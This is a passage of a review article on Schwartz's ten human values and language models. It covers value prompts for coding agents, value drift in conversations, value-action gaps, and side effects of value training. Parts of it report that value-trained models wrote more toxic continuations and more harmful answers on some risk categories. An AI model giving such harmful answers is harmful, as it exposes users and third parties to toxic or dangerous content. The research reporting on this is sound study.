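| Circle Packing | Fits circles of any size into a square | +0.72 | −0.24 |
| Entity Matching | Decides whether two records describe the same product | +0.60 | +0.24 |
| Game 2048 | Plays a game of merging numbered tiles | −0.02 | +0.92 |
| Symbolic Regression | Finds formulas that fit data | +0.30 | 0.00 |
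| SZ-Tetris | Plays Tetris with only two shapes | +0.54 | +0.38 |
| All tasks | | +0.58 | +0.24 |

Delta measures how consistently one group outscores the other, regardless of the margin. On ALE-Bench, every openness run beat every conservation run, but the average openness score was only 12% higher. Delta is also imprecise for a single task. With ten runs on each side, it has to reach roughly 0.5 or -0.5 before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

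The advantage of openness over conservation appears in five of the six tasks. The overall advantage of self-enhancement over self-transcendence comes mostly from Game 2048, since the average delta in the other five tasks is +0.02.

### Why Game 2048 was different

The openness statement changed the agent's code in Game 2048, as it did elsewhere. Programs averaged 438 lines with the openness statement, 306 in the no-values control, and 208 with the conservation statement. The difference in length was even greater on ALE-Bench, where longer programs tended to score higher (rank correlation .54). In Game 2048, length and score were unrelated (−.02). The openness statement therefore seems to have produced longer programs in both tasks but improved scores only on ALE-Bench.

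The large gap between self-enhancement and self-transcendence came mostly from low scores under self-transcendence. Self-enhancement runs averaged 132,455 points, the no-values control 126,177 and self-transcendence runs 78,627, so the difference between the control and self-transcendence accounts for 88% of the gap. The placebo runs also scored below the control, averaging 103,561. Self-transcendence runs scored lower than the placebo runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .069).

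The wording of the statements may explain much of this. The self-transcendence statement included instructions to avoid "a table tuned case by case" and to take no more than a fair share of the computing budget. In Game 2048, the best program in the experiment relied on a large table of learned board patterns, and programs could use their one second of computing time per game in any way. The self-enhancement statement included an instruction to choose changes that raise the measured score. An agent could follow the instructions in either statement without any general concern for other people or for success.

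The placebo's poor result may have a similar cause. Like the value statements, the placebo text included an instruction to pick the change that most advanced what it described. It described a love of birdsong, and it is hard to see how any change to a game-playing program would advance that.

Liang and colleagues also ran a version of Game 2048 in which the agent could adjust settings but couldn't replace the main search program. The range of average scores across the six texts fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70. Value statements probably matter more when a task leaves the agent more choices.

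### Did the statements convey values or advice?

The openness and conservation statements contain practical advice, which the placebo doesn't control for, and the programs clearly reflect it. On ALE-Bench, all ten openness programs used search methods that could draw freely shaped boundaries, while all ten conservation programs kept a simpler method that works column by column. Across all six tasks, the openness programs were longer on average than the no-values control's, and the conservation programs were shorter. An agent told to make bold rewrites would probably write programs like the openness ones even if its instructions never mentioned values.

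Two follow-up experiments address this question but don't settle it. In one, Liang and colleagues had a research agent write two statements based on papers about AI. These matched the other statements in length and format and gave plenty of practical advice, such as measuring results before trusting them. Neither detectably changed scores on ALE-Bench or Game 2048, so advice alone isn't enough to improve a program. But this advice was cautious, and a text recommending bold changes might have worked as well as the openness statement.

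The other follow-up rewrote the openness and conservation statements as rules, as outcomes to maximise and as character traits. On ALE-Bench, all three versions of openness still scored higher on average than the no-values control, though lower than the original statement. But each version kept the advice to prefer bold changes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the value.

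A better control would cross the two, so that each value appears with each kind of advice:

| | Advice to rewrite boldly | Advice to change little |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | You love novelty, so replace whole parts of the program. | You love novelty, so try a different small change each time. |
| Conservation | You prize stability, so replace any part that might fail. | You prize stability, so alter as little as possible. |

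Differences in the programs' size and scores between columns would be due to the advice, and differences between rows would be due to the value. A fifth text could define openness without mentioning code. If it also led to bolder programs, the agent must have inferred how the value applies to coding. Yehudai and colleagues' results suggest that models can do this in questionnaires, where a short definition of a value shifted answers on many other subjects.

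The experimenter could also look for effects outside coding. When a user asks about holidays or careers, an agent that has taken on openness as a value should recommend the less familiar option, while one that has only followed coding advice should answer as it normally would.

Even a statement that conveys a value may lose its effect if the agent can edit it. When Liang and colleagues let agents edit their statements on ALE-Bench, the range of average scores across the six texts shrank by two thirds. Openness runs did worse than before, and conservation runs did better. In a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had grown several times longer and become specific to the task.

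The effect also depends on the model. With the original statements, openness outscored conservation by a larger margin on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, than on Opus. On the still cheaper Haiku, the two averages were close and the programs hardly improved over the 15 sessions. A preference for bold changes may help only if the model is skilled enough to carry them out.

### Prompted values over a conversation

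The coding agent reread its value statement in every session, whereas a chatbot usually gets its instructions once and then has a growing conversation with a user who may hold different values.

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model vs. User* using simulated ten-turn conversations. They tested one pair of opposing values from each axis of the circle: self-direction against security, and universalism against power. They had one model play the assistant and another play the user, and instructed each to favour one value in the pair. To track the assistant's values, they trained a simple formula to estimate all ten from the model's internal activity, and subtracted the score for one value in the pair from the other.

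Without value instructions, all three assistant models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the assistant and the user promoted opposing values, the value that the assistant already favoured prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference which side promoted that value. The 48 cases include both prompting and methods that directly altered the model's internal activity.

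Instructions that opposed the assistant's existing leaning often lost their effect. In one condition, the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to favour power, and the user also pushed for power. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back. By turn seven it favoured universalism again, a reversal that a test ending at turn three would have missed.

Some of the change in a model's scores is not caused by the values in its prompt. When Qwen3-14B had instructions to favour self-direction and the user favoured security, its score fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in later turns. But its score also fell in conversations without value instructions, probably because every conversation on a topic began with the same message from the user. An experimenter therefore needs a conversation without value instructions for comparison before attributing such a drop to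 the prompt.

Repeating the instruction whenever the assistant drifted kept Llama-3.1-8B on the side of power for all ten turns, but it didn't reliably prevent reversals when the target was security. Changing the models' internal activity produced fewer reversals, but in some directions it made the replies collapse into repetition. The measurements are also uncertain, because the formula was only moderately accurate and Liscio and colleagues didn't check its scores for these conversations against human judgement.

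### The gap between stated values and actions

Answers to a values questionnaire may not predict what a model or a person does. In three studies, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared the ten values with common behaviours that express them.

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
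| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Social norms are a plausible reason for the weak relations between values and actions. Most people help a friend move house whether or not they rank benevolence first, so helping is weak evidence of their priorities. Few norms require anyone to go parachuting, so people who do are more likely to value stimulation. Perfect agreement between values and actions is therefore an unrealistic standard for a model meant to resemble a person, though it may still be the right one for an assistant whose developer has promised that it follows certain values.

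*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that seven language models stated with the actions they chose. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios, and paired each scenario with each of the 56 values in Schwartz's original survey. For each of the 7,392 pairs, a model rated how much it agreed with the value and separately chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. In a scenario about work in India, for example, one model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines.

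Shen and colleagues call the gap between models' value ratings and their actions substantial, but its size depends on the measure. Their main measure, the F1 score, averaged .56 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the worst. F1 does not count the most common outcome, in which a model endorses a value and then chooses the action that fits it. By a simple count, the rating and the action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

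Simple agreement overstates how well the models' stated values match their choices. The models endorsed roughly 70% to 80% of the values, so two unrelated sets of answers would still agree about 58% to 68% of the time. Even so, the stated values predicted the choices considerably better than chance, with errors in about one case in six.

The errors varied by value and region. GPT-4o-mini's largest gaps included those for independence and choosing one's own goals, both part of self-direction. Several models were less consistent in African and Asian scenarios than in North American and European ones. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, had an F1 score of .51 for the United States and .30 for Uganda. A researcher who checks a value prompt only in American situations could overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

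Choosing a ready-made sentence is also a limited kind of action. A stricter test would be to have a model predict its own conduct and then observe what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models in how many of 100 similar situations they would take an action or put one value before another. A researcher can compare that percentage directly with how often the model does so.

### Does more reasoning close the gap?

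If models contradict their stated values because they answer too quickly, reasoning before answering should help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* with 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model first indicated which of the ten values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. Two other language models identified the values in each reply, and their labels agreed reasonably well with people's.

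The table shows the agreement between stated values and replies on 500 of the requests. The measure is F1 averaged over the encouraging, discouraging and neutral labels, and random labels would score about .30.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .45 | .42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .48 | .43 |
| Qwen3-8B | .44 | .40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .48 | .50 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three models and raised it slightly in the fourth. All four differences are small but statistically significant.

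GPT-4o often considered stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but took no position on them in its reply. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the reply. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training models to give safe and socially acceptable answers may cause this. Leaving out a value can be reasonable, as when an adviser considers a client's wish for status and decides not to mention it.

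The results also don't show that reasoning is harmful in general. The researchers made every model follow the same four steps, and three of the four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Only the newest, Gemini 3 Flash, improved, so newer models may behave differently.

Correcting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. When a group of AI agents compared GPT-4o's immediate reply with its stated values and rewrote it, agreement between the reply and the values rose from .45 to .54 after one round and .58 after two. Revising the reasoning left agreement almost unchanged, at .43 and .44. The agents used the same labelling method that later scored the replies, so some of the gain may come from writing to suit the labels. But in a blind comparison on 60 requests, human judges who expressed a preference said the reply rewritten in one round matched the stated values better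 than the original 68% of the time.

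## Does training a model on one value change the others?

Training a language model on one value usually changes its answers on some of the others, but no experiment has clearly shown that these changes follow Schwartz's circle. Models also pick up the wording and topics of the training texts, which can affect other answers in ways the circle doesn't predict. Liscio and colleagues point out in *Model vs. User* that training fixes a model's value profile. A developer can rewrite a prompt for each user, so side effects matter more in training than in prompting.

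### What the circle predicts

If Schwartz's circle applies to training, raising power should also raise its neighbours, achievement and security, and lower its opposite, universalism. In the sine-wave version of this prediction, the effect on each value depends on its angle from the trained one:

change in a value = change in the trained value × cos(angle between them)

If the values are evenly spaced and power rises by 1 point, achievement and security should rise by 0.81, and tradition and hedonism by 0.31. Conformity and stimulation should fall by 0.31, benevolence and self-direction by 0.81, and universalism by 1.

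Real effects are likely to be much smaller. *Value Faces* (2026) measured the values people expressed in conversations and found an average correlation of only .26 between adjacent values and −.17 between opposing values. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses the circle to help a program detect values in text. It treats opposing values in the same text as unlikely but possible, because a writer may describe a tension or compromise between them.

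Models may show the same pattern. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified a direction in models' internal activity for each value. The arrangement of these directions matched Schwartz's circle better than it did when the value labels were shuffled, and the match was closer for the four higher-order values than for all ten. Training that moves a model in one value's direction could therefore also move it partly in the directions of neighbouring values.

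Training could also lower every rating, change only the trained value, or teach the model something else the texts have in common. To distinguish these effects, an experimenter has to train one value and let the other nine change freely. Not every study of value training does this.

### Lowering a value with questionnaire answers

Nie and colleagues trained models to give one value the lowest rating and keep their original ratings for the rest. They combined their 594 value descriptions with differently worded questions to make 16,000 examples. They trained a separate version of Falcon3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for each value. They also trained a control version of each model in the same way, but with no ratings changed.

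On descriptions the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points on the six-point scale. Ratings of the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points. Ratings of hedonism fell by only 0.58 points at most, probably because the dataset contained few descriptions of it.

The small changes in the other values are weak evidence about Schwartz's circle, because the training itself limited them. The measure also ignores direction, so a rise in universalism counts the same as a fall. Despite the limit, when the researchers lowered security in Llama, its ratings of the other nine values changed by 0.89 points on average.

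Nie and colleagues also tested whether the training affected moral judgements. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdict that someone who strongly holds that value would give. In one post, someone who had just got out of debt refused to lend a friend a large sum. A person who values security would find the refusal reasonable, so a model trained against security should become more likely to blame the poster.

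The researchers scored the change in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts, weighting the expected verdict +1, the opposite verdict −1 and the remaining one +0.5. A shift of 10 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one would score 20. Qwen averaged 18.5, Llama 10.6 and Falcon 5.1, so even Qwen's result is equivalent to a shift of about 9 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one.

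Training against self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism changed verdicts in the expected direction in all three models. Training against conformity did not do this in any of them, although it lowered their conformity ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points.

The wording of the descriptions seems to be part of the reason. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only a fifth contained words of action such as "choose" or "support". Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions in more active language and other values' descriptions in more restrained language. The table gives the scores before and after rewriting.

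| Value | New wording | Falcon3 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | More active | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence | More restrained | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism | More restrained | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

Changing the wording reversed the direction of the effect in six of these nine cases. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the value the same, but an active description of conformity can easily sound like benevolence, so the rewriting may have changed the value as well as the style.

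In a second test, the models played text adventure games that award points for achievements and record harmful acts as violations. After training against achievement, all three models scored lower and committed fewer violations in total. The drop in violations could be a welcome side effect, or a model that pursues fewer goals may have fewer occasions to break rules. Training against power had mixed results.

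### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen let the other values change. They call the side effects of changing one value the Value Alignment Tax, and built a set of scenarios to measure it. As in Shen and colleagues' study of stated values and actions, the scenarios covered 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values. A language model wrote two everyday scenes for each combination of country and topic, then one action for and one against each value in every scene, which gave 29,568 actions. In a family breakfast scene, the action for hedonism was to pour plenty of maple syrup on the pancakes and savour it, and the action against it was to cook for the children and go without a longed-for cup of coffee.

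Models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after Chen and Shen tried to make them value security more, or value power, hedonism or stimulation less. They prompted four models with two, four or eight examples of decisions. They also trained one of the four, Qwen3-4B, with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and with preference optimization, which teaches it to favour one answer over another.

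One of their measures is the average change in another value divided by the size of the change in the target. If power falls by 0.10 and achievement by 0.05, the side effect on achievement is −0.5. The tax itself measures whether values change together. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen correlated the changes across scenarios, and then combined the correlations:

tax = √(ΣR² / 10)

Here R is the correlation between the changes in two different values, and the sum counts each pair once in each direction.

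For the four main targets, the tax from prompting was between 0.09 and 0.15. Chen and Shen emphasise that interventions with similar effects on the target can have different taxes, but the tax hardly seems to depend on how much the target changes. One prompt moved hedonism by 0.02 in GPT-4o-mini, with a tax of 0.14, and another moved it by 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a tax of 0.13. If changing the target value caused the tax, a change about forty times as large would probably have produced a higher one.

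A tax of 0.12 also corresponds to a typical correlation of only about .04 between the changes in two values. Correlations that small often arise by chance in a few hundred observations, so the tax needs to be compared with the score that shuffled data would produce.

Chen and Shen conclude that the side effects reflect the circle, mainly because the values with the highest taxes, often including conformity, tradition and security, cluster in one part of it. However, a value's tax measures how strongly it moves with the others, not in which direction, so three adjacent values could all have high taxes without moving together. The strongest links also often joined values far apart on the circle. The theory predicts that such links are negative, but Chen and Shen found both positive and negative ones. A direct test would check whether links turn from positive to negative as the angle between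 two values grows.

The training results are even harder to interpret because training didn't always change the targeted value as intended. Both methods were meant to raise security, but on average they lowered it, by 0.12 with fine-tuning and 0.15 with preference optimization. Fine-tuning lowered stimulation by 0.25, as intended, but had almost no effect on power.

In one case, a model seemed to become less benevolent after reading examples of decisions against power, although on Schwartz's circle less power should go with more benevolence. In a scene at a crowded health fair, the model first guided families to the services and offered to watch their children. After reading the examples, it stood back and let the families manage alone. It may have treated directing people as an exercise of power even when it helped them. Chen and Shen chose this case because the change was large, so it doesn't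 show how often this happens.

### Values and harmful answers

Some side effects make a model less safe. For *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on 154 value profiles. Of these, 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. The other 14 were artificial, with one value or one higher-order value rated 6, the maximum, and the rest rated 1. The models learned to write arguments that fitted a profile, and then to rate their agreement with statements about values.

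On average, the value-trained models were more toxic than the original. The researchers had each model continue 3,000 provocative sentence openings ten times each. The value-trained models wrote at least one toxic continuation for 31% of the openings, compared with 17% for the original model and 5% to 6% for versions trained to follow ordinary instructions. Toxic training texts can't explain the increase, because only 5 of more than 8,000 texts scored above 50% for toxicity.

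Choi and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests from two collections, covering 11 and 14 risk categories, and tested which values were associated with more harmful answers. The table lists the main relationships they discuss.

| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
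| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Security | | Personal financial advice |

These results don't fit the circle well. Power and achievement are neighbours, but one was associated with more hate speech and the other with less. Conformity and hedonism are opposite each other if the values are evenly spaced, yet both were associated with more harmful answers about political campaigning.

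Some of the relationships may be due to chance. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible relationships, and about 12 would pass the usual 5% test even if none were real. Choi and colleagues cite psychological research that fits several of their findings, but some of their explanations look like guesses made after the fact. They suggest, for instance, that models trained on universalism may have helped with deception because the models treated deception as a way to serve the common good.

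The explanations based on the training texts are more convincing. People who appealed to power as a value often said that violence must be prevented, which may be why models trained on power gave fewer violent answers. The texts on stimulation included a debate about police entrapment in which both sides were strict about crime, and models trained on stimulation were less willing to help with illegal activity. In both cases, the models seem to have learned an opinion that happened to appear alongside the value in the texts.

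The researchers also told models to disregard the value related to a risk. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The table gives average scores for the models trained on that value.

| Risk and related value | No instruction | Told to be safe | Told to disregard the value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
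| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

Telling these models to disregard the value worked better than telling them to be safe. In three newer models without value training, the instruction to disregard the value lowered the scores by only 0.07 to 0.52 points, and the safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Choi and colleagues didn't compare this with an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so the reduction may not depend on which value the instruction names.

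The original Llama-2 model gave slightly more harmful answers than the value-trained models in these three categories, scoring 4.31, 3.51 and 3.94 without any instruction. Training on universalism therefore didn't make the model more willing to help with deception. The correlation only means that models trained to prize universalism were more willing than models trained on other profiles.

### A value or a surface feature?

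When a value always appears with another feature, a model could learn either one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the value or the other feature.

They give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has understood what the patient cares about will recommend any doctor who explains things well. One that has noticed only the specialty will recommend family doctors, including those who don't explain the options.

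To reproduce this coincidence, the experiment shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always picks the option with a certain value and a certain surface feature. In the test question, the two options swap surface features, so the value now appears with the other feature.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Universalism, formal language | Justice, informal language |
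| Test question | Universalism, informal language | Justice, formal language |

The model has to predict which of two options the user would pick, one that follows the value or one that follows the style. The benchmark uses six moral duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and the five Schwartz values with a social focus. Its surface features include how an AI addresses its user and whether it adapts to the user's behaviour.

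Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Every model scored below 50%, and reading 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. The average fell to 25% when the models reasoned step by step, and rose only to 33% when they were told explicitly to follow the value. The models did best on tradition (51%) and universalism (42%).

The low score seems to come from the difficulty of working out the user's preferred value from the choices alone, not simply from a failure to recognise values. Models did well when the researchers told them which value the user preferred. People did well too, picking the right option 91% of the time when told the value.

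A model that follows the style isn't necessarily wrong, because the examples support both explanations equally and someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may like it. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't give people the same task, so it isn't clear that people would score above 0.50. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models read the examples in a prompt, so the experiment didn't test training. But the rewritten conformity descriptions and the entrapment debate suggest that training has the same problem. Anyone writing value materials should therefore vary the style and topic of the texts for each value. If every text about tradition is formal and every text about stimulation is chatty, a model trained on tradition may mainly learn to write formally. The writer can make half the texts for each value formal and half chatty, and split topics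 such as work and family the same way. A final test should combine a value with a style or topic that was rarely or never paired with it in training, such as a chatty question about tradition. If the training has no effect there, the model probably learned the style.

### Predicting side effects before training

Developers usually want to train a model on many values, and testing every combination would be too expensive. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training on one value changes the others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They trained four models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using both fine-tuning and preference optimization, and then measured all 66.

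The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions. The researchers scored how well a model's actions fit each value before and after training. To calculate the effect of training, they divided a rise in score by the largest possible rise and a fall by the largest possible fall. If training on one value raises another's score from 0.6 to 0.8, the rise is half of the possible 0.4, so the effect is +0.5. If the score drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the fall is half of the possible 0.6, so the effect is −0.5.

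Liu and colleagues then tested whether training a model on one value had more positive effects on similar values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of .05. Similarity in the models' internal activity predicted them much better. The researchers represented each value as the difference between the model's activity for answers that supported it and for answers that opposed it, and the best version of this method reached a correlation of .45. The highest possible correlation was about .89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

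These results suggest that definitions of values are not enough to predict the side effects of training. Liu and colleagues cite one case in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect one would not expect from a definition of empathy.

The study compares ways of grouping values, including a scheme of 16 categories based partly on Schwartz's theory. These categories separated values with different training effects 1.62 standard deviations better than random groups did. Four groups based on models' internal activity did so 2.61 standard deviations better than random groups. Schwartz's theory may therefore carry some information about side effects, but less than the models' internal activity does. The study doesn't test Schwartz's circle directly, and its comparison ignores the order of the values, which is what the circle adds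 to a list.

Similarity between values also helped to predict whether a model would keep to them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into its replies. Models trained on sets of more similar values were more likely to return to them (correlation .43). An assistant trained on power and universalism might therefore be easier to divert from its values than one trained on universalism and benevolence, though nobody has tested those pairs.

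### Which values resist change

Some values may be harder to change than others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how prompting, step-by-step reasoning and training affected each of the ten values in two small models. The table gives the size of the shift for some of the values.

| Value | Llama-3.2-3B: prompt | Llama-3.2-3B: fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B: prompt | Qwen2.5-7B: fine-tuning |
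|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Power | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Conformity | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Benevolence | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The researchers concluded that a prompt is enough to change most values, but that power and tradition are deeply rooted. They classed tradition in Qwen as so resistant that only new pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, would change it.

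The result for tradition held up better than the result for power when Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a different dataset. Tradition was the only value that a prompt again failed to move in either model, whereas a prompt was enough to move power in both. In 14 of 20 cases, their recommended method was the least resource-intensive one that worked. Always recommending a prompt would have been right in 17.

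Nie and colleagues' training lowered models' ratings of tradition by 1.7 to 2.7 points, so even tradition isn't always hard to change. They used different models from Zhang, Chen and colleagues and trained directly on ratings, which may be easier to change than the answers in that group's survey.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prompted the models to raise or lower one value at a time, and the other nine stayed close to their original levels. This seems to conflict with Rozen and colleagues' finding that naming one value in a prompt shifts the others in a circular pattern. Different instructions may explain the conflict. Rozen and colleagues asked a model to answer as a person who holds the value, which encourages it to imagine that person's other priorities in a way that a request for a particular score on one value doesn't.

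### Where the findings agree

In these studies, researchers could usually shift the value they targeted, at least on questions similar to the training examples. The conservation values were the least predictable. Training against conformity didn't carry over to moral judgements, training to raise security lowered it, and tradition was hard to shift with prompts. Each problem appeared in a different study, so the three may not share a single cause, though Nie and colleagues found that descriptions of conservation values generally use more words of restraint.

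There is stronger agreement that a value's name or definition is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Rewriting the descriptions changed the effect of training, models followed style more often than values, and written definitions barely predicted side effects.

To test the circle directly, a researcher would raise and lower each of the ten values in separate training runs, using texts that vary in style and topic, and leave the other nine values out of the training. They would then compare the direction and size of each change with the angle between the values. They should use the original scores as well as the centred ones, since centring alone can produce small falls. A control model should be trained on similar texts that favour no value. The test would take 20 training runs per model, plus the control. Liu and colleagues' study used 392 runs across four models, so a test of this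 size is feasible.

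## Are ten human values the right set for AI?

Schwartz's ten values are good for describing what users care about. They don't determine what an AI ought to do, and they leave out some qualities people want in an AI, such as accuracy and transparency. Researchers have built other lists from text that language models write, or from opinions on a single subject. Those lists usually fit the material they came from better, but they are less useful for comparing an AI with a person.

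### What people value and what an AI ought to do

Schwartz's theory describes what people consider important. Whether an AI should act on those values is a moral question that surveys alone can't answer. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people can be mistaken, so what they choose or believe doesn't establish what is right. If a survey found that everyone ranked power first, an AI would still need a further reason to pursue it.

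The word "values" adds to the confusion. Schwartz uses it neutrally, but Gabriel says an AI aligned with values does what an individual or society believes it morally ought to do. A model could therefore match a user's Schwartz profile perfectly without being aligned in Gabriel's sense.

Many people want some power, such as authority or wealth, and an AI can reasonably help a user prepare for a promotion. But that doesn't mean the AI should seek authority for itself or help the user dominate colleagues. Gabriel notes that some preferences concern how other people behave, and that acting on them automatically could restrict those people's freedom. This warning applies directly to power, which includes control over people.

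Hedonism raises other problems. It is unclear whether an AI can feel pleasure, and in practice a hedonistic AI is one that recommends enjoyable things to users. Users often welcome this, for example when they are planning a holiday. But Gabriel points out that people also want things that harm them, for example because of addiction or because they give too little weight to the future. An AI that always favoured its user's pleasure would therefore sometimes harm the user.

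Anyone who trains a model on the ten values has to make judgements like these. The training method BaseAlign gives the model a target from −1 to 1 for each value, and its developers chose the targets themselves. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates targets from people's choices between pairs of replies.

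| Value | Developers' target | Target from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Security, conformity, benevolence, universalism | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction, power | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stimulation | 0 | −0.1 |
| Achievement | 1 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 0 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues describe the two sets as a close match, which is true for eight values, but hedonism and achievement changed places. People may simply have chosen the replies they enjoyed, which would be a weak reason to make hedonism a goal. Schwartz's theory doesn't determine which set is better.

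Schwartz's theory doesn't establish which values an AI should follow, so that would take a moral argument. Gabriel compares six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and well informed), interests, or values. He sees several advantages in values, including that moral principles can combine the other goals. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

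Acting on Schwartz's values would require principles that determine when one person's values give way to another person's rights, and whose interests count, including whether those of future people and animals do. Schwartz's circle shows that the motives behind power and universalism conflict, but it gives neither value priority.

Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He doesn't think developers need to discover the one true morality first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair public deliberation, and allows them to vary somewhat with local customs and the practice in question. Surveys of the ten values could inform that deliberation by identifying where people disagree. Gabriel also thinks common moral beliefs deserve respect partly because they help communities cooperate,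 a practical reason that applies more to benevolence than to power.

### Which values people treat as moral

People don't treat all ten values as equally moral. In *Varieties of Values*, Jung and Clifford (2024) surveyed 863 adults in the United States about 21 values: Schwartz's ten, six political values such as limited government, and five "moral foundations" from another theory, such as care and fairness. Each person said whether they agreed with each of six statements, then rated how much each answer was connected to their fundamental beliefs about right and wrong, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

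The table gives the average ratings for Schwartz's values among people who endorsed the statement.

| Value | Moral rating |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 4.02 |
| Universalism | 4.02 |
| Benevolence | 3.98 |
| Tradition | 3.63 |
| Security | 3.47 |
| Self-direction | 3.46 |
| Hedonism | 3.15 |
| Stimulation, achievement | Between 2.92 and 3.15 |
| Power | 2.92 |

Care had the highest rating of all 21 values, at 4.25. Jung and Clifford had predicted most of this pattern. They argue that morality exists to help people cooperate, so values about a person's own success or excitement should seem less moral. Surprisingly, conformity rated as high as universalism. One of the conformity statements was about obedience and respect for parents and older people, which many Americans evidently regard as a moral matter.

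The lowest ratings are still close to 3, which meant "somewhat", so people who endorsed power or achievement didn't regard them as morally irrelevant. The ratings also leave out everyone who rejected a value, including anyone who may have rejected power for strongly moral reasons.

In a second part of the survey, participants judged people whose values differed from their own. Disagreement was much more divisive when it concerned a highly moralised value. If users react to AIs in the same way, a mismatch on benevolence will put them off more than a mismatch on stimulation. The effect of a value match would then vary from value to value, which would be another reason not to rely on a single contrast. But the survey asked about people, so an experiment with AI advisors would have to test this.

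These ratings are also descriptive. They record what Americans believe about right and wrong, and Gabriel's point that people can be mistaken applies equally to them.

### What the list leaves out

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and sorted the values those papers studied under Schwartz's ten. They chose his theory because it applies in many cultures, covers individuals and groups, and was already common in research on language. But Schwartz developed it without AI in mind, so the team added a fifth higher-order value to his four, for what people want from AI tools. It covers usability, which includes convenience and adaptability, and human-likeness, which includes transparency, autonomy and awareness.

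The review also found that researchers had neglected much of the original list. No paper in the review examined loyalty, obedience, ambition, family security or protecting the environment.

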